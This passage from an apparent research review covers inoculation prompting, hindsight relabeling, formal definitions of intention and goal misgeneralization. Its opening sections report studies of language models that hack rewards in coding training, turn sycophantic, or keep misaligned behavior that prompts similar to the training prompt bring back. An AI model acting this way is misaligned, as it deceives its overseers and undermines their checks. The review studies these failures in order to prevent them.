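Inoculation does not always work this well in reinforcement learning. In the coding experiments from *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model without inoculation hacked 49.8% of the time under its training prompt. Inoculated models hacked between 23% and 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt, and the results varied a lot between runs. By contrast, two models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) hacked nearly every time under the training request and almost never after it was removed.

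Such a clean split may also mean that the model still has the behavior and will show it when given the right prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained inoculated models on three datasets. The models did well on standard tests, but misalignment returned with the training prompt, harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was less common, but still occurred, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning. Anthropic's training probably has both features, so it may be less affected.

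Other ways of treating emergent misalignment have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code, but the rate was 25% when the questions were formatted to resemble the code data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) partly explains why some prompts bring the behavior back. The strongest ones put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt produces, and the similarity of these states predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording does.

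Some of the protection may come from repeating the same sentence throughout training, whether or not it requests the behavior. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about honey, sometimes worked nearly as well as an inoculation prompt. A model that always sees the same sentence in training can learn to show everything it was taught only when that sentence is present. In the formula, this corresponds to a small k, which keeps out wanted traits along with unwanted ones.

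In one of Riché and Warncke's experiments, the training answers were playful and in French, and a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both traits. Using thousands of rewordings of the request brought back most of the French and only a little of the playfulness. But in most of their other experiments, rewording also brought back much of the unwanted behavior. They still think inoculation mostly targets the unwanted trait when it works well. Their evidence comes from fairly small models, with one training run per result.

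Sycophancy is a difficult case because a model that stops agreeing with a wrong answer still has to give the right one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely gave the right answer on a math test designed to prevent shortcuts. Tan and colleagues have also become more cautious. In the 2025 subtitle of *Inoculation Prompting*, they claimed that the technique can "suppress" traits, but in the subtitle of the 2026 ICLR conference version, they claimed only that it can "reduce trait expression".

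### Showing the model what to do when nobody asks

When every training example contains a request for bad behavior, the model never sees how to behave without one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, therefore use varied ordinary prompts for a small number of examples without the bad behavior, and the inoculation prompt, which requests that behavior, only for the rest. In their main experiments, the clean examples were 5% of the data, repeated until they made up a quarter of training.

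Across six combinations of model and behavior, this left less unwanted behavior under ordinary prompts than standard inoculation did and preserved more of the wanted behavior. Repeating the clean examples with the inoculation prompt still on them helped less, so the choice of prompt also mattered. Mistakenly placing bad examples under ordinary prompts did considerable damage, while mistakenly placing clean examples under the inoculation prompt did little. When a developer is unsure about an example, inoculating it is therefore the safer choice.

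The bad behavior still appears if someone asks for it, and several groups have tried to make the request harder to reproduce. Riché and colleagues replace the request with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted behavior. They attach the adapter while the model learns the main task, then remove it. This also works for behavior that a prompt cannot elicit, such as hate speech from a model that refuses to write it. In nine experiments, the basic version strongly suppressed unwanted behavior and left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the wanted behavior. Variants that preserved more of the wanted behavior also left more unexpected triggers.

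Africa and Holmes replace the English request with a new token, a unit of text that users cannot type. They teach the model what the token means, use it as the label in training and remove it before release. After training on reckless sports advice, one model protected by the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the English request. With the new token, the rate was 0.1%. The token did not prevent sycophancy or harassment, and one of the three models lost some of the wanted behavior. An attacker with access to the weights could still recover part of the bad behavior in two of the models, and Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behavior rather than deleting it.

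How the model learns the token also matters. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the model learned a token at an earlier stage of training. Differently worded prompts containing it all increased misalignment, and ordinary synonyms for it often did too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) proposes training the model afterwards to give its normal answers even when the inoculation prompt is present.

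### Describing the judge

A label can also describe how the developer judged an answer. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator, including its faults, to each training prompt. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training.

In one experiment, a model learned to judge simple sums while training rewarded it for agreeing with users, even when they were wrong. The size of this reward varied, and a label described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the model was given a label describing an evaluator that could not be swayed at all, which it had never seen in training. It then accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave no benefit, so the descriptions had to be accurate. The 21.6%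 figure is an average over nine runs with very different results. The model learned to use the label in six runs and stayed sycophantic in three.

In the other experiment, a model trained on politically slanted articles was more even-handed when the prompt described an unbiased evaluator. It scored 64.8%, compared with 49.8% without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels offset only part of the harm from the slanted data.

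Harris and colleagues contrast evaluation-conditioned training with inoculation, which tries to cut the link between training on bad behavior and what the model does later. It

keeps that link and relies on the model to work out what a better judge would want. Schmidhuber's relabeling method and the Decision Transformer similarly rely on the model to extrapolate when a user asks for a higher reward than any in the data.

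### Whether requested acts stay requested

Critics of hindsight relabeling and supporters of inoculation agree that the label affects what a model learns from an act, but disagree about whether labeling an act as requested makes the model more or less likely to do it when nobody asks. The critics worry that the model will learn to treat its accidents as intended, while inoculation researchers expect it to produce the behavior only when someone requests it.

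The two sides disagree partly because they compare relabeling with different alternatives. Inoculation researchers assume that the model will train on the bad behavior anyway, so their alternative is to present it as a good response to an ordinary request. Adding a matching request is usually better. This fits Ding's finding that failed web tasks made a model worse when it copied them under their original requests and better when it copied them under new ones. But a failed attempt can also be kept in the data as a failure or left out. Compared with either option, relabeling it as a success adds a behavior for the model to copy, and the inoculation results give no reason to think this makes the behavior rarer.

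The two methods also differ in whether their labels are meant to be used after training. Nobody is supposed to give a released model its inoculation prompt, but a user might want it to "put a mug in a fridge". That errand also resembles the original one of cooling a cup. Since inoculated behavior can return under similar prompts, a habit learned for the fridge errand could also affect the cooling errand, and the model might stop once the cup is in the fridge.

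The formula from Wichers and colleagues suggests how large this effect might be. If a model told to put a mug in a fridge would already go straight there, training on a record of it doing so changes almost nothing. A record that includes a detour to the microwave is less expected under the same label, so training on it makes the detour more likely, and some of that change may carry over to other errands. The mask that Li and colleagues use would prevent this by leaving the detour out of the loss. The formula comes from experiments with single answers, so applying it to a long errand is a guess. A developer could check it by giving the model the new errand before training, counting how often it already makes the detour, and then testing the trained model on other errands.

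## When an outcome counts as intended

Relabeling can misdescribe an agent only if the agent's aim is a fact separate from its behavior. If it is, the label "put a mug in a fridge" can correctly describe what happened to the mug even though the agent was not trying to put it there. If there is no separate fact about the aim, a label that fits the behavior cannot be wrong about the agent's purpose, and the objection that relabeling presents accidents as purposes is much weaker.

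### One act, many descriptions

Modern discussion of this problem starts with Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe pointed out that an action has many descriptions, and the agent may know what she is doing under some but not others. The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Frey (2023) discusses a case in which Smith asks Jones why he is "waking up poor Fido". The question presupposes that Jones is waking the dog on purpose, and Jones can reject the question, for instance by replying that he didn't know the dog was there.

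In the kitchen example, a single action puts a mug in a fridge, starts to cool it, fills a space on a shelf and uses up one of the agent's steps. An agent that was following its instruction could explain that it put the mug in the fridge to cool it, and that it wanted a cold mug to put in the cabinet. It would have no such reason for filling the space on the shelf. Cooling the mug is a means of getting a cold mug into the cabinet, but the relabeled goal includes only the cooling.

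Anscombe also held that people ordinarily know what they are doing without observing themselves. Newstead (2009) reports in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* that many philosophers found this claim confused or false, but defends it by stressing that such knowledge is practical. Anscombe illustrates practical knowledge with a man who fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows him and lists what he takes. Thompson (1998) explains in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* that if the basket doesn't match the list, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes his list.

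A relabeling program changes the goal to match the outcome, just as the detective writes his list to match what the shopper buys. This is not dishonest, but in outcome-conditioned imitation, the program then gives the detective's list to a new shopper as an example of how to follow instructions.

### Goals as good predictions

An observer can usually tell what someone is intentionally doing, though *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* notes that this does not explain what an intention is. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can only guess at, with the view that it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on how others interpret a person. His own account combines parts of both. An observer takes the intentional stance towards something by assuming that it has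 beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them, and using this to predict what it will do. If that strategy reliably works, then on Dennett's account the thing has those beliefs and goals, and nothing further needs to be found inside it.

Goals can still be real. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett describes real patterns in human affairs that people pick out by talking about beliefs and desires, and that survive many kinds of physical disturbance. For example, a guest who means to come to dinner will arrive by another road if the first is closed.

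Dennett's view lets an observer assign goals from outside, but that alone does not support relabeling, because a good prediction has to cover more than the behavior already on record. "It wants a mug in the fridge" and "it wants a cold cup in the cabinet" predict the same behavior until the mug is in the fridge. Li and colleagues keep only the part of each record that leads up to the achieved goal, so the relabeled example ends just where the two predictions would start to differ.

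The intentional stance is also harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model's beliefs are less stable, because a change of context easily alters them and models readily respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. A goal that predicts a model's behavior well in one conversation may not do so in the next.

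### Why behavior does not settle the goal

Even a complete account of an agent's behavior leaves its goal open. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior. The planner includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits a policy π if p(R) = π, and very different pairs can fit the same one:

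- An agent that wants the mug cold, and picks the best action for its goal, puts it in the fridge.
- An agent that wants the mug warm, and picks the worst action for its goal, puts it in the fridge.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is one line long, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy. Watching the agent in more situations does not help identify its reward function, since the result already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

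Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any program that describes a fitting pair also describes the policy, since one can run the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. Several absurd pairs are barely longer than that minimum. One combines the planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner takes only a few more symbols, so the agent that wants a warm mug and always blunders is about as simple as the competent one.

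The theorem assumes a programming language that can express these operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person.

The second absurd pair is close to final-state relabeling, which also explains whatever happened as what the agent wanted. To do better, an observer has to assume something about how the agent makes decisions. The inverse reinforcement learning formula assumes that agents usually do well at their tasks. Developers have a firmer basis for their assumptions about a robot trained with Hindsight Experience Replay, because they wrote the rule that turns its value estimates into actions, whereas nobody wrote such a rule for a language model.

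An exact answer may not always be necessary. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward functions that fit all the data may lead to the same result in a given application. If a household agent only has to put mugs in fridges, it makes no difference whether its goal is cold mugs or full fridges. It starts to matter when someone asks the agent to put a cold cup in a cabinet.

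### Whether the agent would still have acted

Another approach is to consider whether the agent would still have had a reason to prefer its action if the outcome were going to happen regardless. If not, it acted to bring that outcome about. If it would have done the same thing anyway, the outcome was a side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turn this idea into a definition. They describe the world by variables, with equations for how some affect others, and give the agent probabilities and a utility for each way things could turn out. EU is expected utility by the agent's own lights, and REF(a) is a set of alternative actions for comparison. An agent that does a intends to affect a set of variables O if O is part of some set O′ for which

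EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′, with O′ fixed at the values it would have under a), over all a′ in REF(a),

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same condition.

The definition uses the larger set O′ because people can act for several reasons. In one example, Louis plants a bomb that will kill both Rufus and Sibella, and gains 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his reason to plant it only if both deaths are certain anyway, so he intends both. The rule about smaller sets keeps side effects from counting as intended. If Louis gains only from Rufus's death, making that death certain is enough to remove his reason, so Sibella's death is a side effect.

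An agent intends a particular result only if it also believes that the result is possible, and no other result it thinks possible has a higher expected utility. So when a surgeon's patient dies, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Whether an outcome counts as intended depends on how the observer sets up the problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the observer's model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the hit but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, that person intended the death. The result also depends on which alternatives the observer compares. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend.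 Compared with having no job, he intended both results, but compared with another job at the same pay, he intended only to impress her.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in how this definition handles particular results. They imagine a recommendation program that earns a reward whenever a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app on, which is the best result for the program, but the program cannot influence it. Under the definition, the program intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep.

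Their repair is to define intention separately for each setting, meaning each way that the factors outside the model could turn out. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and each variable in Y has its own set of settings. For every variable in O, that set includes e.
2. Some alternative policy π̂ in the comparison set satisfies E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π̂, with each variable in Y fixed, in its chosen settings, at the value it would have under π).
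3. No smaller set of variables or settings would do.

The program now counts as intending the user to watch if its recommendation affects whether they watch, but not if the user is asleep. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if, in its own picture of the world, its decision was a cause of that outcome, which rules out lucky accidents.

The second condition refers to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which are hard to examine in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioral version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly higher utility.

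### The mug in the fridge

Suppose the household agent gets 10 points for a cold cup in the cabinet and loses 1 point for each action. It plans to put the mug in the fridge, take it out and carry it to the cabinet, for a total of 10 − 3 = 7. The plan would normally fail without the first action, but if someone else were going to put the mug in the fridge anyway, the agent could skip that action and get 10 − 2 = 8. Since 7 ≤ 8, the second condition holds, and the agent intended the mug to be in the fridge. It did not intend to fill a space on the shelf, because it would not get a cold cup just because the space was going to be full anyway.

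The relabeled goal is therefore an intended outcome if the agent was following its instruction and thought the mug was a suitable cup, but it was intended as a means. The definitions count both means and ends as intended, so telling them apart requires a second experiment in which the mug is already cold.

| What the agent wants | Someone else will put the mug in the fridge | The mug is already cold |
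|---|---|---|
| A cold cup in the cabinet | Takes it out and carries it to the cabinet | Carries it straight to the cabinet |
| A mug in the fridge | Leaves it alone | Still puts it in the fridge |
| Nothing in particular | Acts as before | Acts as before |

All three agents could leave the same record up to the moment the mug goes into the fridge. They would behave differently only if events had gone differently, and the record doesn't cover those cases. Relabeling also removes the original instruction, which was the best clue to which row applies.

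ALFWorld is a simulation, so a developer could run these experiments. But the proof covers agents that adapt perfectly, and relabeling is mostly used on agents that fail. A weak model might carry a cold mug to the fridge because it usually takes mugs there, or because it failed to detect that the mug was cold. Ward and colleagues also warn that anything that adapts to changes may count as having intentions under their behavioral definition.

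Language models bring another difficulty, because an experimenter often has to change the situation by telling the model about it. This works in simple cases. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", it dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped once the user had said the word, but not when the user said "apple". In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence changed more than whether the user knew how to make the explosive.

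### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers measure how strongly an agent's behavior points towards a goal, without deciding whether it had that goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that a goal is worth ascribing if it improves predictions. For a given goal they build a family of model agents π_β, which are as random as possible for their level of success. The number β runs from perfect avoidance of the goal, through indifference at 0, to perfect pursuit. An agent's score is

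the maximum over β of E[ sum over decisions of ( log π_β(decision | situation) − log(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of options at each decision. This is how much better the best model agent predicts the behavior than random guessing does. A mouse that can go left or right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, scores 0.19. One that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

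A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is as unlikely to be accidental as consistent pursuit, and they note that a minus sign would distinguish the two. The score therefore measures how far behavior is organized around the cheese, but it is little help in identifying which of Armstrong and Mindermann's two agents produced that behavior.

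The measure corrects for easy goals, much as log Z does. In a small grid world, the score for the true goal fell as the experimenters enlarged the target area from one square towards four. But the score stayed high when the program could search for the goal that best explained the behavior, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, so reaching those alone seemed to be its goal.

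A theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. If the only way to cool the mug is to put it in a fridge, an agent that wants the mug cold will score at least as high for the mug being in the fridge as for it being cold. A relabeler that picks the means as the goal has therefore found a goal that, by this measure, fits at least as well as the real one.

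Users of the measure must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a recording alone is not enough. The calculation may be impractical in large environments, and the result depends heavily on which outcomes users choose to examine. Any agent without randomness looks perfectly directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes.

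A thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), proposes a measure that separates pursuit from avoidance. It compares the agent with the policies most and least likely to reach a goal in a known environment. If those policies would get the mug into the fridge 90% and 10% of the time, the agent's agency is 0.8, meaning its choices matter a lot. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, it is three quarters of the way up that range, so its "intention quotient" is 0.75. A clumsy agent that tries hard can get the same quotient as a skilled one that makes little effort. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes work by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this by testing what a model can do, then checking how much of that ability it uses on a task. This requires experiments on the agent as well as records of its behavior.

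Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any of these methods measures an objective property. Their main objection is about how precisely a goal can be specified. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or simply not to be hungry, and an observer can always add another condition to the goal. The same objection applies to the mug experiments, since "a cold cup" and "a cup that has been in a fridge" are nearly equivalent in ALFWorld. But it does not rule out coarser distinctions. For example, if an agent carries a cold mug straight to the cabinet, its final goal was not to have a mug in the fridge.

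They also doubt that goals can be read from inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and a second program given only the finished weights could not identify which task each network had learned. Goals are especially hard to read from weights, however, because many different sets of weights can perform the same task. Examining a network's activity while it runs has been more successful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines probes of this activity with changes to the agent's environment.

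The most detailed results come from Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a coding model prompts that listed two to four subtasks, and looked for an internal state that appeared before the model started a subtask, lasted while it worked, and could lead to different code in a different programming language. They found such a state in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They could correctly describe the next subtask from the activity of these heads over 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. Transplanting the activity into a program in another language made the model carry out the same subtask about 87% of the time.

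This provides evidence about an aim without relying on the outcome, which no relabeled record does. But the evidence comes only from short coding tasks with the steps spelled out. When the same method was used to identify the unstated rule behind a set of examples, it was right only 36% of the time on average. The method also reads out the next step, so for the household agent it might well report "put the mug in the fridge" without showing what the step was for.

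Sen Sharma and colleagues found that the model kept rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far. It did not seem to rely on a goal formed once at the start. When they made a larger set of 250 attention heads read a different task description partway through, the model switched to the other task's next step about 94% of the time. If household agents work in the same way, each action depends partly on the instruction. A developer who keeps the original instruction, the full text of the attempt and the model's weights from that time can recompute the model's internal activity and look for what it was aiming to do when it moved the mug. With only the relabeled record, the same calculation would show the activity of a model told to put a mug in a fridge.

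## Whether relabeling changes the goals a model pursues in new situations

Knowing why an agent put a mug in a fridge is useful mainly for predicting what it will do with the next cup, in a kitchen it has never seen. It could fail there by opening cupboards at random until it runs out of steps. In goal misgeneralization, by contrast, the agent works efficiently towards the wrong result, for example by putting every cup in the fridge and leaving it there.

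### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but in training it didn't distinguish getting the coin from going right, and going right seems to have been easier to learn.

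The game generated a new layout for each level, so the agent learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles, but it did not learn to look for the coin. Placing the coin in a random location in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting, and that its behavior be more probable if it has some goal than if it follows a fixed rule without one. The second requirement allows for the possibility that the agent was not aiming for anything, which final-state relabeling leaves out.

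*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to any learning system. It counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system can do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, and its behavior fits some other goal. In one example, the language model Gopher saw ten sample dialogues in which the computer asked the user for the values of two unknowns in an arithmetic expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. By this definition, an agent that leaves a cup in the fridge has misgeneralized only if it could have finished the errand, which excludes incompetent agents, such as one that never learned to use a cabinet.

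### Direct tests in 2025 and 2026

Training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if too few training levels separate that goal from the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as distinguishing if an agent could pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the right one. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly on every level then averages at most α below the best possible score. If training stops once the agent is within ε of that score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent.

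The experiments used mazes where a mouse had to find cheese but could learn to head for a corner or a dish instead, and a game with keys and chests. With ordinary training, agents reliably pursued the right goal only when about 1% to 10% of the training levels, depending on the game, distinguished it from the wrong one.

Their remedy chooses training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program shows it more of those levels. In the corner game, every version of this method generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%. One version did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. It estimated the best possible score from the agent's own best score, which is misleading on levels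 where the agent has never done well.

The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it went to first. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent preferred that feature more strongly and learned less about the second object's new feature.

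In those mazes, agents generally followed shape more than color. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. It is therefore hard to predict which feature an agent will treat as its goal.

The clearest demonstration in language models is an artificial one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered correctly when the prompt began with "Distribution: A" and refused when it began with "Distribution: B", and Bob did the reverse. At first the model played each about half the time. Reinforcement learning on the A prompts then selected for Alice, including her refusals. The model's accuracy on the A prompts rose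 from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions with B prompts fell from 0.40 to 0.

None of these experiments used relabeling, but they suggest checking how often relabeled data distinguishes a wrong goal from the right one, which goals come first in the data, and how much the model's behavior depends on the label.

### Too many easy goals

An untrained agent mostly achieves easy things, so relabeling its attempts mostly produces easy goals. In the game that Matthews and colleagues use, goals range from "collect 1 wood" to "craft a diamond pickaxe". Early attempts will supply many examples of collecting wood and probably none of crafting the pickaxe. Hindsight Supervised Learning reweights its household data because of the same imbalance.

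Langosco and colleagues expect wrong goals to be simpler than the intended one, or to be achieved more often. In their game with keys and chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the experimenters made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, because it had learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

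Relabeling a failed attempt as "collect keys" also turns a means into a goal, but under a separate instruction. This is harmless if the network distinguishes the two instructions, but it may learn to treat them alike because they rarely call for different behavior. Suppose 3% of the errands in a household dataset require a further step after an object reaches its first resting place, and the other 97% end there. An agent that always stops there scores 97 out of 100, and training may end before it corrects the error.

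Brown and Young's results add to the concern, since easy goals dominate relabeled data early in training and early preferences can persist. But their agents were not given a goal as input, and they trained on one object at a time. A network that learns hundreds of labeled goals together may behave differently.

Matthews and colleagues remove the bias towards achieved goals by updating the estimates for every goal at every step. This helped with hard goals but sometimes hurt performance on easy ones, because the network had to produce estimates for all the goals at once rather than only for the current one. They therefore train it alongside a network that takes the commanded goal as input.

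### One outcome, many goals

Every outcome satisfies many goals, so the relabeler has to choose how to describe it. Including every detail of the final state makes the goal too strict, but a short label may leave out something important.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, study the first problem in robots. If the goal is the exact state that a robot reached, success means matching the position of its arm and the speed of its joints as well as the position of the cube it moved. Their method, Goal-Set Hindsight Relabeling, adds a query to each label. The query q contains a 1 for each variable that counts and a 0 for each that does not, and the distance from a state s′ to the goal g is

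(1/n) × the sum, over all variables i, of qᵢ × (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)²,

where n is the number of variables that count. The robot succeeds if this distance is small enough. A state with 10 variables belongs to 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such goal sets, and one recorded attempt can serve as an example for any of them.

On simulated manipulation tasks, the average success rate rose from 24.5% with exact-state goals to 55.0% with queries. It was 60.6% when goals were restricted in advance to the variables that mattered for the official task, but a robot trained that way can pursue only that kind of goal. A single network trained with queries could place a cube, turn it or move the robot's hand to a given point, depending on the query. It still did poorly when the goal combined the cube's position and orientation. In a simple maze with no irrelevant variables, the success rate was about 47% with all three kinds of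 label.

These tests measure performance on tasks like those in training, not misgeneralization. The method does make the meaning of a goal explicit, which could help in cases like the yellow line, since a query for color alone would specify that shape is irrelevant. But if every object in the data is a yellow line, "reach something yellow" and "reach a line" produce the same successes and failures, and the network therefore has no evidence that they differ. Relabeling changes only how past attempts are described, so it cannot add the examples, such as red lines, that would distinguish the two goals.

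For language models, the more likely problem is a label that leaves something out. The label "Put a mug in a fridge" leaves out that the mug became cold and that the agent left it there. A model could therefore learn that leaving things in fridges is part of what users want, or that it is irrelevant. Li and colleagues' household relabeler lists every achieved goal from a fixed set, which makes the labels less arbitrary, but only within that set. AgentHER writes one request for each failed attempt, so the label depends heavily on which details its writer includes.

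### Goals that nobody can reach

A relabeled goal is always one that the agent reached, so an agent trained only on relabeled goals never sees an example of a goal it cannot reach. In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects agents that plan by imagining intermediate targets.

The main test environment, SwordShieldMonster, is a grid with pools of lava. The agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, and then approach a monster. The attempt ends if the agent enters the lava or approaches the monster without both items. The agent cannot drop either item, so once it picks up the sword, it can never return to a situation in which it has no sword. A separate network, the generator, proposes three kinds of targets for the agent's plans.

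| Kind of target | Example | Likely error if training omits such targets |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable from here | A distant square on an open path | The agent thinks the target is out of reach and chooses a riskier one |
| Never reachable | A square completely surrounded by lava | The agent plans a route through an impossible situation |
| No longer reachable | Having no sword, after picking one up | The agent plans to return to a situation it has left for good |

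In tests with a planner called Skipper, about 3% of the proposed targets were never reachable and about 5% were no longer reachable. Even a few such targets can do damage, because an impossible target may look like a shortcut to the monster.

Zhao and colleagues therefore add an evaluator, a network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target and rejects targets that seem out of reach. For a step from s to s′, it updates its estimate D for target g by

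D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target g and infinite if the attempt ended there without satisfying it. For an impossible target, D is never 0, so repeated updates keep raising the estimate. This works only if the target appears in the training data, and ordinary relabeling omits some targets. The "future" and "episode" rules take targets only from the attempt itself, so they never include situations that cannot exist. Only "episode" includes situations that the agent can no longer reach. If attempts are short, both rules also omit distant targets that the agent could reach.

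Two further relabeling rules fill these gaps:

- "Generate" labels a recorded step with a target that the generator has just proposed. The evaluator then trains on the same kinds of impossible target that it will meet during planning.
- "Pertask" labels a step with a situation from any past attempt at the same task. If the agent found the sword first in one attempt and the shield first in another, the rule can pair "sword but no shield" with "shield but no sword", which is out of reach.

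The standard mixture takes half of its labels from "episode" and a quarter from each new rule. Nearby reachable targets still matter most, so replacing "episode" entirely would waste training.

Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper on 50 layouts and tested it on new ones, some with more lava. With the evaluator, Skipper made much smaller errors about both kinds of unreachable target, chose them less often and defeated the monster more often in the new layouts. The evaluator also helped LEAP, which plans a chain of targets and can fail if one of them can't be reached, and Dyna, which learns from imagined steps. The researchers call the improvements significant and present them as curves averaged over 20 training runs, without a single summary number.

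A thesis by Zhao (2025), *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, reports fuller and slightly more mixed results. In SwordShieldMonster, LEAP was best at avoiding targets that were no longer reachable when its mixture included "pertask". But it performed best in new layouts with the mixture of "episode" and "generate", probably because that mixture taught the evaluator most efficiently about reachable targets. The best rule also differs between parts of the same agent. Zhao trained the generator with the "future" rule because the broader rules made it propose more targets that were no longer reachable. Zhao argues that research on relabeling has concentrated on how quickly agents learn and neglected these failures.

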